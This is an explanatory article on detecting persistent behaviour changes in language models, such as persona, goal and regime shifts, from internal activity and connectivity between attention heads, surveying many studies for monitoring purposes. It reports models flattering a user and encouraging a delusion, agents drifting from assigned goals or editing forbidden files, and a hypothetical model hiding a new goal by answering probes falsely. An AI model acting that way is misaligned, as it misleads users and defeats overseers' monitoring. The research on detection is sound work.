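# Detecting mode switches in language models from time-resolved internal connectivity

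## Long interactions, internal activity and the idea of connectivity

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training gives each model a usual way of behaving, most often that of a helpful assistant, but this behavior can change in the middle of a long conversation. A model that gave cautious advice may begin to flatter the user, or an agent may start working toward a different goal. A mode switch is a change from one persistent way of behaving to another. One possible way to detect a switch is to check whether the activity of parts inside the model that used to vary independently has begun to vary together, or the reverse. Brain researchers have measured how activity varies together in people's brains for three decades, and they call it functional connectivity.

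*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which the change is easy to see. A simulated user talked about AI consciousness with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. At first Qwen wrote that it was not aware in the way the user was, though it also denied being only a pattern matcher. The user kept pushing, and later mentioned that family members were worried. By then Qwen was writing, "You're not losing touch with reality," and it went on to call the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind."

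Anyone reading the transcript can spot the change. Could something inside the model have revealed it too?

In this case, the model's internal activity did change. Lu and colleagues had already compared its activity in its ordinary assistant role with its activity while playing characters from a list of 275, and they used the difference as a direction for measuring how assistant-like the model was at any point. This measure fell as the user pushed, and it stayed low while Qwen encouraged the delusion. The user was simulated and Qwen 3 32B was not a frontier model, so the episode shows that such a change can happen but not how often. It also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers knew beforehand which contrast they cared about. Detecting a switch that nobody has prepared a signal for is harder, and connectivity might help with that.

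### Tokens, context and fixed weights

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is roughly a word, or three to four characters, according to the rule of thumb in *Context Windows Aren't Memory*. The model takes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

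The text that a model can use at a given moment is its context. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, compares it to a "working memory." Anthropic now gives its limit as either one million or 200,000 tokens, and the larger figure is enough to hold *War and Peace*. A turn consists of one message and the model's reply. On every turn, the input is the whole earlier conversation plus the new message, so by the twentieth turn it includes nineteen of the model's own replies, along with any flattery in them. When an agent runs a search or opens a file, the result is also added to the context.

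The context does not always preserve everything that happened in a session. Some Claude models drop their earlier reasoning from the input on later turns, and in very long sessions the software may replace old exchanges with a summary. The context may therefore no longer contain the passage that triggered a change in the model's manner.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns a context into probabilities. They ordinarily stay the same throughout a conversation. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) note that deployed agents run on models whose weights change infrequently, if at all. The three work for a company that builds memory systems for agents, and their own method for making an agent learn from experience also leaves the weights unchanged. It stores lessons as text, which the agent can later fetch back into its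 context. One exception dates from November 2026, when Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model with 27 billion parameters repair a broken version of itself, according to Downes's (2026) commentary on their paper, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026).

Leaving such systems aside, and assuming that the operator does not swap models partway through, the probabilities at each step depend only on the context. A mode switch must therefore come from what has accumulated in the context or from chance in sampling. Chance can have a large effect. In another of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the first message assigned Qwen the role of a broker of inside information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions then drew it back toward its assistant role. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs. Each sampled token also becomes context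 for the next, so an early chance difference can make two runs of the same conversation diverge permanently.

### What a unit does at each token

Qwen is a transformer, the design that most current language models share. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (64 of them in Qwen 3 32B). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that vector as the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no computing itself.

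Every token position has its own stream, and attention heads carry information between them. A head at the current position scores the tokens up to and including that one, mixes information from their streams in proportion to the scores, and adds the result to the current stream. This is how a remark about worried relatives, made many turns ago, can affect the word the model is writing now. The heads in a layer work in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Each layer also has a block of artificial neurons, which works on one position at a time.

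Anyone with access to a model's internals can record what each of these units does at each token. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) reduce a head's activity to one number per token, the length of the vector it adds to the stream. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) record individual neurons instead. Either way, the numbers for one unit, in token order, form a time series, like hourly temperatures from a weather station. A conversation of 10,000 tokens would give 10,000 readings for every head.

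"Time" here means position in the text. A model processes a user's whole message at once, but its attention heads use no information from later tokens. The measurement at each token therefore cannot depend on what follows, so token order can still be treated as order in time.

### Two units and a correlation

Suppose two heads, A and B, each have only two levels of activity, 4 (low) and 6 (high). The table shows their activity over two stretches of 20 tokens. The numbers are invented.

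| | First 20 tokens | Next 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 5 | 9 |
| Only A high | 5 | 1 |
| Only B high | 5 | 1 |
| Both low | 5 | 9 |
| Mean activity of A | 5 | 5 |
| Mean activity of B | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation of A and B | 0 | 0.8 |

Each head is high on exactly half the tokens in both stretches, so its mean stays the same, but the timing changes. In the first stretch, B is equally likely to be high whether A is high or low, while in the second the two are nearly always high or low together.

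Correlation quantifies this. To compute it, we subtract each head's mean from its activity, multiply the two differences at every token, and average the products. We then divide by both standard deviations, which measure how widely each head's activity spreads around its mean. In the example, every difference is +1 or −1 and both standard deviations are 1, so the correlation is the share of tokens on which the heads agree minus the share on which they disagree. This gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the first stretch and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second.

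Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence, usually a correlation, between the activity of two units over some stretch of tokens. It is a second-order signal because a correlation is based on the average product of two activities, whereas a first-order signal such as the mean averages the activity itself. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which gives 523,776 pairs to compute correlations for.

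Lu and colleagues took a first-order measurement from Qwen. They measured activity along a fixed direction, which amounts to adding up the activity of many units in fixed proportions, and then averaged the result over the tokens of each turn. The sum of A and B averages 10 in both stretches, so this measurement would not change. The variance of the sum rises from 2 to 3.6, but the averaging discards that information.

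However, a third unit in a later layer that becomes active only when A and B are both high would be active on 5 tokens in the first stretch and 9 in the second, so its mean would change. A change in correlation probably has to pass through some unit like this to affect what the model writes, which suggests that a second-order change in one place will tend to show up as a first-order change in another. The case for measuring connectivity is therefore practical. Someone monitoring a thousand heads may not know which later unit to monitor, but could still notice that the correlations between the heads have changed.

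### From brain scans to transformers

The idea of connectivity comes from functional MRI, a brain scan that tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In 1995 Bharat Biswal and colleagues reported on scans of people resting with no task to perform. They took 512 images, one every quarter of a second, and compared the signal at one spot in the motor cortex, chosen using an earlier finger-tapping study, with the signal across the rest of the brain. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* recounts that slow fluctuations at that spot rose and fell in step with those in other regions involved in movement.

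Many of Biswal's colleagues suspected an artifact. One senior investigator blamed the result on letting graduate students design experiments, according to *Brain network mapping and glioma pathophysiology*. Biswal later ruled out blood vessels, head motion and breathing as the main causes, and the field accepted the result. The suspicion was still reasonable, and it returned strongly when researchers began to track changes in connectivity during a scan, because they have reported many that were not real.

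Recordings from single neurons suggest that the example of A and B is plausible. In *Epidural cerebellar stimulation drives widespread neural synchrony*, researchers stimulated the cerebellum and recorded from neurons in the motor cortex. Correlated firing rose by about 30 percent on average across 2,425 pairs of neurons. Unlike in the table, the firing rates of individual neurons also changed, but without a common pattern.

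Li and colleagues adapt the method to transformers by treating attention heads as brain regions and the residual stream as the white matter that connects them. Instead of scanning a resting subject, they run the model on a large and varied collection of text. They rightly call the analogy "purely methodological." A transformer has no blood flow to blur the signal, and researchers can measure every unit's activity exactly. But correlations are harder to interpret in a transformer because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and their activity may rise and fall together for that reason alone. In both brains and transformers, a correlation between two units does not establish that one affects the other.

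The measure might still catch a mode switch. For example, some heads might respond to signs of distress in a user's messages, and others might help produce words of caution. While the model behaves as a careful assistant, the two groups are active at the same points in the conversation. After a switch, each might be active just as often as before, but no longer at the same points as the other. Their mean activity would look normal, but the correlation between them would fall sharply. It is unknown whether real models change in this way, and no published study appears to have tested whether shifts in connectivity reveal a change of persona or goal in a long conversation. Zheng and colleagues compute one set of correlations for each passage of 256 to 1,024 tokens, and Li and colleagues compute one for an entire collection of 50,000 or 100,000. These correlations average over the whole text,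 so they would hide a switch halfway through.

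## What counts as a mode switch

A test of whether connectivity reveals mode switches needs a rule for deciding whether a switch took place. A mode is a way of behaving that shapes many successive outputs. A change from one mode to another counts as a switch if it happens within a single context, while the model's weights stay the same.

Each part of this definition rules something out. A model that gets one sum wrong and the next ten right has made an error without changing how it behaves. A model that stops using semicolons has changed persistently, but the change affects very little of what it writes. If the operator retrains the model overnight, any new behavior comes from the change in weights.

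In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a behavior persists from one reply to the next. They gave language models series of questions and marked whether each reply showed a certain behavior, such as refusing. They then added the probability that the behavior continues after a reply that shows it to the probability that it stays absent after a reply that does not. The sum would be 1 if earlier replies made no difference. It averaged 1.31 across three models and six datasets. Refusal scored almost 1.6 and hallucination (making up facts) only about 1.1, so refusal is much more like a mode, while hallucination is closer to a series of separate errors. However, they had arranged the questions so that neighbors were similar, and similar questions may draw similar replies whatever came before. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions, which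 fits either explanation.

### Asking the same questions twice

What a model writes may change only because the user wants to discuss something else. One way to distinguish this from a mode switch is to ask the model the same questions at two points in the conversation and compare its answers. *SPASM* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this with personas, in which researchers question a model about its persona before a conversation starts, repeat the questions at later turns, and measure how much the meaning of the answers has changed. The same procedure could test for any mode if the questions are varied enough. It is best to ask them in a copy of the conversation, because asking them in the original would add to its context.

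By this test, a change of topic is not a switch, because a conversation can move from cooking to tax law without changing how the model would answer any given question. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, removed the effect of topic in a different way. They had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics. They then converted every response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for that topic. The results still differed by model, and each model's final responses fell in a separate region. So a model's manner can be measured separately from the topic, although this experiment compared different models, not two modes of one model.

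Forgetting an early instruction can be a mode switch if the instruction shaped much of the model's behavior. A model that forgets to write dates in a certain format changes little else, but one that forgets an assigned character may change all of its answers. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models fictional characters to play, such as the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The models' answers to a personality test gradually moved away from the character and toward the answers they gave with no character assigned, so in effect they were returning to their default mode. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports a proposed cause, which is that the conversation outweighs the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation) as it grows longer.

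Such a gradual change, with no clear moment of switching, is called drift. Goals can drift too. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to edit only certain files and at first complies, but gradually starts editing forbidden directories. Drift can leave a model in the same mode as a switch would, and whether the two are sharply distinct depends on how abrupt switches are.

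Role-play at a user's request changes the model's manner, but it differs from other switches because someone asked for the change and can normally end it. Withdrawing the request does not always undo its effects. In experiments reported in *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then told the model to ignore those arguments. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B still gave the wrong answer a probability 0.66 higher than it did without the earlier pressure. A retraction by the user fully restored normal behavior in at most 3 of 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the pressure from the context restored it in all 14. These tests concern a single answer, so they make it plausible, but do not establish, that a whole mode can outlast its cause.

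### Persona, goal and regime

Modes come in several kinds, and one kind can change without the others. A persona is the character a model presents, including its name and voice. A goal is the outcome its actions serve. A behavioral regime is a general habit, such as asking before acting or agreeing with whatever the user says.

A travel company might have a cheerful assistant whose job is to find the cheapest suitable hotel. If it starts to favor hotels that pay the company a commission, but stays just as cheerful, only the goal has changed. If a customer asks it to talk like a gloomy detective and it still finds the cheapest hotel, only the persona has changed. If it starts booking rooms without asking for confirmation, only the regime has changed. A monitor that tracked only the assistant's voice would detect the change of persona, which is harmless, but miss the other two changes, which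 could cost the customer money.

In practice, the kinds of mode switch are not fully independent. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, at the start of conversations, models assigned a character were more likely than the same models without one both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Changing a model's voice can therefore also change its conduct, even when nobody asked for that.

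### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to five cases in which the answer is not obvious.

| Case | Mode switch? | Should a monitor raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a pirate voice and the model keeps it up | Yes, of persona | No, if the model's goal and conduct stay the same |
| A model writes both sides of an argument | No | No |
| An agent moves from planning to debugging | No | No |
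| A model pursues a new, unauthorized aim with no visible sign | Yes, of goal | Yes |
| An agent continues a transcript in which another agent had already drifted | No | Yes |

The pirate comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) explains that a request to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Guidelines are the instructions that context alone can override. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) commits to never letting customization of its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, override any principle above the guideline level. The pirate may therefore swear, but may not help with a crime that the ordinary assistant would have refused to help with. Both behaviors involve the same switch of persona, but helping with the crime also involves a switch of regime.

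A model that writes one paragraph for a proposal and another against it briefly uses two voices to fulfill a single request. A model that argues one side for 20 turns comes closer to having a persona. Even then, something more stable seems to underlie the persona, since Ko and Geiping found a similar separation between models when they replaced the assigned sides with a neutral role.

Debugging is the harmless case that is hardest to distinguish from a mode switch, because it can last for thousands of tokens and affect everything an agent writes. It doesn't count as a switch under the repeated-question test, since an agent that is still working properly would give the same answers during planning and debugging about what the project is for, which files it may edit and when it must ask permission. Its internal activity may still change a great deal between the two stages, perhaps more than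 if it quietly adopted a new goal, so a monitor cannot judge the importance of an internal change by its size.

A model can switch modes without any visible sign in its replies. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, responded to a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the failure to software that included the persona in the system prompt only on the first turn of a session, though the earlier conversation stayed in the context. In ten reconstructed sessions where the user did not mention Paul's name, the agent's replies seemed normal. But when the user then asked, "who am I talking to right now?", it identified itself as Claude all ten times. In a related test, putting the persona back restored Paul within the same conversation in all five trials.

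This was a change of identity, and a direct question was enough to expose it. A model hiding a new goal might answer such questions falsely, and then the test with repeated questions would fail too. Evidence from inside the model would be most valuable in that case, but researchers would also have the most trouble confirming that an alarm was correct.

In the last case, a model does harm without switching modes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents in a simulated stock-trading task mostly kept to their assigned goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them a context in which weaker agents had already drifted, the recent agents often continued the drift. Such an agent would have the wrong goal from its first token, so a monitor that compared its activity only with its own earlier activity would detect nothing unusual.

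A mode switch is a change in how the model behaves, and whether it is harmful depends on what the operator and the user have allowed and on what the new mode leads the model to do. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models refused more unsafe requests as their assigned characters faded, which most operators would welcome. A school that had deployed a Socratic tutor would regard the same fading as a failure, because the tutor would start handing out answers. Connectivity could at best help show whether a switch has happened, because judging harm requires knowing what the model was permitted to do.

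### How evidence can build up to a switch

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of how a new persona takes over. They treat a language model as if it assigned a probability to a concept, such as a narcissistic persona, and the remaining probability to its absence. They call the first probability the model's belief in the concept. Dividing it by the second gives the odds, and the natural logarithm of the odds is zero when the two are equal. Their formula is:

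log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples of the persona in the context, and b is the log odds before any examples, which is negative for a persona the model would not normally adopt. The constant γ sets how much the examples count. If α is between 0 and 1, later examples count for less than earlier ones. The term am represents activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. The steering strength is m, and a is how strongly the model responds to it.

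Examples and steering are very different interventions, but in this account they simply add up. A model that has been steered toward a persona needs fewer examples to adopt it. The number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not is the crossover point, N*, which follows from setting the log odds to zero:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with five sets of statements, each matching a persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, with "Yes" or "No" as the possible answers. Before the question they placed between 0 and 128 similar exchanges, all answered as the persona would. For each number of examples, they sampled 100 different sequences and averaged the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer.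 They repeated this at many steering strengths and fitted the four constants separately for each combination of model and persona.

The predicted crossover points correlated closely with the observed ones, at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, but not on new personas. Someone monitoring an unfamiliar switch would need it to predict the crossover for a persona it had never been fitted to.

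A simplified example shows why steady accumulation can look like a jump. Suppose there is no steering, the log odds start at −5, and every example adds 0.1, so α is zero. The log odds reach zero after 50 examples. The probability of the new mode is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which gives these invented but exact figures:

| Examples in context | Log odds | Probability of the new mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
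| 20 | −3 | 5% |
| 40 | −1 | 27% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 60 | 1 | 73% |
| 80 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.3% |

Every example has the same effect on the log odds. The first 20 raise the probability by about 4 percentage points, while the 20 between 40 and 60 raise it by 46. A person reading the replies would see little change over many examples and then a rapid change, even though nothing special happened at example 50.

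### Smooth averages and sudden turns

Real conversations may be less orderly than the fitted curves, which describe averages over 100 sequences. Averaging can hide jumps. If the model switched abruptly in every sequence, but after a different number of examples each time, the average would still rise smoothly.

The researchers also supplied the examples in the experiment, whereas in a conversation the model's own replies become part of the evidence. Suppose, in the simplified example, that each reply in the new mode adds 0.1 to the log odds and each reply in the old mode subtracts 0.1. At log odds of −1, the model replies in the new mode only 27% of the time, so each reply lowers the log odds by about 0.05 on average. At +1, each reply raises them by the same amount on average. Conversations that start near the crossover would therefore drift toward one mode or the other, depending on chance.

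An ideal Bayesian learner, one that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, would not behave like this. If it were fed data drawn from its own predictions, those predictions would stay the same on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested language models for this property and found violations. This result does not show that beliefs run away as in the example, but it suggests treating the formula as a good description of average behavior rather than as the procedure a model carries out.

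Free text is even more irregular. In a follow-up paper, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence how happy or sad the story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. Emotions in a story are not modes of the model, but a conversation also contains conflicting evidence, so a model might cross the midpoint several times before settling.

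A single token can also sharply change the likely outcome of a response. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through answers written by GPT-3.5, an older model, token by token. Wherever another token had been reasonably likely, they substituted it and sampled 30 continuations, which let them estimate how probable each final answer was at every point in the text. In one case the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote the name "Mia," after which nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara. A statistical test for sudden changes found at least one in 63% of the answers to a letter puzzle, in 7% of short stories and in none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. These are changes in the outcome of one answer, and personas or goals may not change at the same rate.

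### Dating a switch

To evaluate a detector, researchers need ground truth, an independent record of when the change happened. In the simplified example, the change doesn't happen at a single moment, since the probability of the new mode passes 10% after 28 examples and 90% after 72. If researchers recorded the switch at example 50, they would count an alarm at 35 as false and an alarm at 65 as late, although the model was partway through the change both times. Recording the whole interval, or the probability at every point, would be fairer.

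The date assigned to a mode switch also depends on which sign of change the researchers choose. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a model's written reasoning is interrupted at successive points and the model must answer immediately. A model could often answer correctly early on but then answer wrongly at a later point, and its answers became consistently correct only near the end. Similarly, a model's first reply in a new mode could come long before its last reply in the old one.

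A model's text and actions can indicate different times for a mode switch, or no time at all. For *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers searched an agent's reasoning for the sentence in which it settled on the action it went on to take, and found one in only 753 of 1,276 decisions (59%). They separately measured which action the agent would choose if forced to act in the middle of its reasoning. Internal activity might indicate yet another time for the switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when models change during training, the internal change and the change in behavior need not happen together or be equally abrupt. The same may be true within a conversation, so an alarm triggered by internal activity before any visible change could be either a false alarm or an early detection.

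Resampling offers a partial solution. Researchers could stop a conversation at many points, sample several continuations from each, and record what share are in the new mode. The sampling has to be random, because a model that always picks its most likely token will reproduce the same text when restarted partway through, which would make it seem committed from the beginning (*When Does a Language Model Commit?*, 2026). The method also takes a lot of computation. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each GPT-3.5 answer they analyzed, and an agent's run can be far longer than one answer.

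Alternatively, researchers can induce a switch so that they know when they intervened, though the switch may come at a different time. After Fraile Navarro removed the Paul persona from the system prompt, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions that had included a rich conversation with a person. When a single automated status check replaced that conversation, the agent treated Paul as someone else in 8 of 10 sessions.

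## Evidence that models change mode during long interactions

Researchers can only test a detector of mode switches on switches that occur. They have documented many changes of persona and far fewer changes of goal. In much of this work, it is hard to tell whether a model has entered a new mode or is only responding to the text it was just given.

### Moving away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues, who recorded Qwen's conversation about AI consciousness, made the most detailed measurements of a changing persona. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are publicly available. Each model played 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answered 240 questions as each character under five differently worded instructions. A second language model filtered out answers that were not in character. The researchers then averaged the residual stream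 at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each character.

They did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave in its ordinary role, then subtracted the average character vector from the result. The difference is the Assistant Axis. A model's position on this axis measures how assistant-like it is, and Qwen's position fell during its conversation.

The axis does not seem to be an accident of this subtraction, because Lu and colleagues found a direction close to it in all three models when they left out the assistant and looked for where the character vectors differed most. Pushing activity along the axis also changed behavior. The researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Its normal answer was that Alibaba had developed it, but when they pushed its activity away from the assistant end, its answer was that it had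 been born in São Paulo.

To see how models move along the axis in conversation, the researchers had three frontier models play users with invented backgrounds. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The tested models stayed near their usual position when helping with coding and writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user, even though no user was trying to make them break their rules. These results are averages over many conversations, so they could hide sudden switches, as the crossover model's fitted curves could.

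Lu and colleagues also kept a model near its usual position with activation capping, which adds back some of the axis whenever activity along it falls below a preset level. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a dangerous role, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability.

### A new state or a reply to the last message?

If a model's position depended only on the latest message, it would have no persistent mode for a detector to find. To test how much position depends on that message, Lu and colleagues used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages to predict the model's position in its next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

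The first result suggests that the model mostly follows its input. However, the researchers note that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far. Someone who has spent ten turns discussing machine consciousness writes differently from someone fixing a bug. Much of the 53% to 77% could come from telling therapy apart from coding. The 10% is also hard to interpret, because neighboring messages in a conversation are usually similar. The model may therefore move little between turns, and much of that movement may be noise that no message could predict.

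A cleaner test is to give the model the same message after different histories. Lu and colleagues came close to this in another experiment. A model received one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question in the first turn, then received a harmful request in the second, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful requests after each of 2,750 first turns. The further a model was from the assistant end in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second, with absolute correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

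The position at one turn partly predicts harmful answers at the next, but it accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance. The role instruction was still in the context at the second turn and may have caused both the position and the answer. The particular role also mattered, since angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

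### What coding sessions do to a persona

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the history much more and kept the final question fixed. They collected 57 real work sessions, mostly software projects, from people using the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex CLI (OpenAI). In a procedure they call snapshot-then-probe, they copied a session at a chosen point, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length, divided into the same turns.

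The main test used five questions about the model as a coder, such as what its favorite programming language was. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically answered that it had no personal preferences, but partway through a coding session it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant." Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

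The researchers gave 23 models from ten organizations the same Claude Code session. The table shows six of them. Each score is an average over 12 points in the session, except for Kimi K2.6, which they tested at only one point.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
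| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Llama 3.3 70B and Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, seem not to have changed. Opus 4.1 is a doubtful case because its score was already below 1 after filler, which left little room to fall. However, when told to output one command and nothing else, it complied 17.5 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Newer models vary just as much. In tests on ten sessions in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

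The final question was the same each time, so these gaps must come from the earlier context. But they are poor examples of a switch partway through a session. Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 and a gap of 0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly, with no visible jumps. As with inherited goal drift, a monitor looking for changes within a session would have detected little.

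Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects also produced almost the same gap, so the models seem to have responded to agent transcripts in general more than to the particular history of a session. A single reminder of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual manner.

### Why two studies of coding disagree

Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models close to the assistant persona, while Ding and colleagues found that coding sessions moved most models away from it. The first study stopped at 15 turns, and the second followed a session for 9,643 agent steps. Length cannot be the main reason for the conflicting results, because some of the change in the second study appeared within 25 steps.

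The choice of models does not explain the difference either. Qwen 3 32B was one of the three models that stayed near the assistant end in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, but in *ContextEcho* it had an average drift gap of 0.47, and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions.

The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activity while the model answered coding requests, and their analysis indicates that such requests move it toward the assistant end. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions. A model could well keep working as an ordinary coding assistant and still describe itself differently when asked.

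The source of the transcript may also matter. Qwen wrote its own replies in Lu and colleagues' conversations, but in *ContextEcho* it continued a session in which another company's model had written the earlier replies, so it may have been imitating that model's style. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how most of their models drift in sessions the models generated themselves.

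They also tested directly whether the two measures were linked. They gave Qwen part of a coding session and pushed its activity back along the Assistant Axis, toward its position with no earlier context. The position recovered, but the answers became slightly less assistant-like. The researchers pushed at only one layer and did not check whether the text stayed fluent, so the result does not refute the axis. The same direction may even mean something different after a long coding session. Still, a model's position on the axis can recover without its usual behavior returning, and anyone using the axis to label mode switches would have to allow for that.

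### Where long conversations settle

A model may also change mode under the influence of its conversation partner. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate each other, and repeated this with several models. The conversations started close together and moved apart over 20 turns, ending in a different region for each model. They call these regions attractors, a term from physics for states that a system tends to settle into. They also mention an earlier finding by Anthropic that in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss."

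When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the partners usually ended closer together than after talking to copies of themselves. The distance between them shrank by 24% on average, though one partner often moved further than the other. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way toward its partner's usual end region, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. Some models became more flattering when paired with a flattering model.

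These events are promising targets for a detector because the change builds up within the conversation and researchers can reproduce it. But a monitor that followed only the line between two known modes could miss a large part of the change. Besides moving toward its partner, a typical model moved sideways by about 80% of the distance between the two end regions. Some of that sideways movement is probably ordinary variation between conversations, which can spread over the other 383 dimensions of the measurement. Ko and Geiping analyzed the text of the replies, so what happened inside the models is still unknown.

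A model's stated opinions can also change as its context fills up. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) compared models' answers before and after they debated, read or did research. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases.

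Models can change their answers even when nobody is arguing with them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to a set of political questions. Six models that researched a topic on the web changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. However, the answers moved consistently in the political direction of the reading, which chance would not produce.

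The effect seems to be broader than learning particular facts. For two of the models, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, and this did not consistently reduce the change. The general outlook of the text seems to have influenced the models, which would resemble a new mode more than a changed opinion on one issue would. But the researchers asked their questions immediately after the debate or reading, and did not test whether the new opinions would survive a change of subject, as a mode would have to.

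### Changes of goal

There is much less evidence that models change goals. Most of it comes from one simulated task in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), designed so that an agent's actions reveal its goal. The agent manages a fund and must either maximize profit or minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and no stock serves both goals. The agent then receives news articles and emails that pressure it toward the other goal without ordering it to switch.

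All four models tested drifted to some extent. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the share of the budget going to profitable stocks fell by 51 to 93 percentage points compared with runs without pressure. More forceful instructions reduced the drift considerably. With them, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

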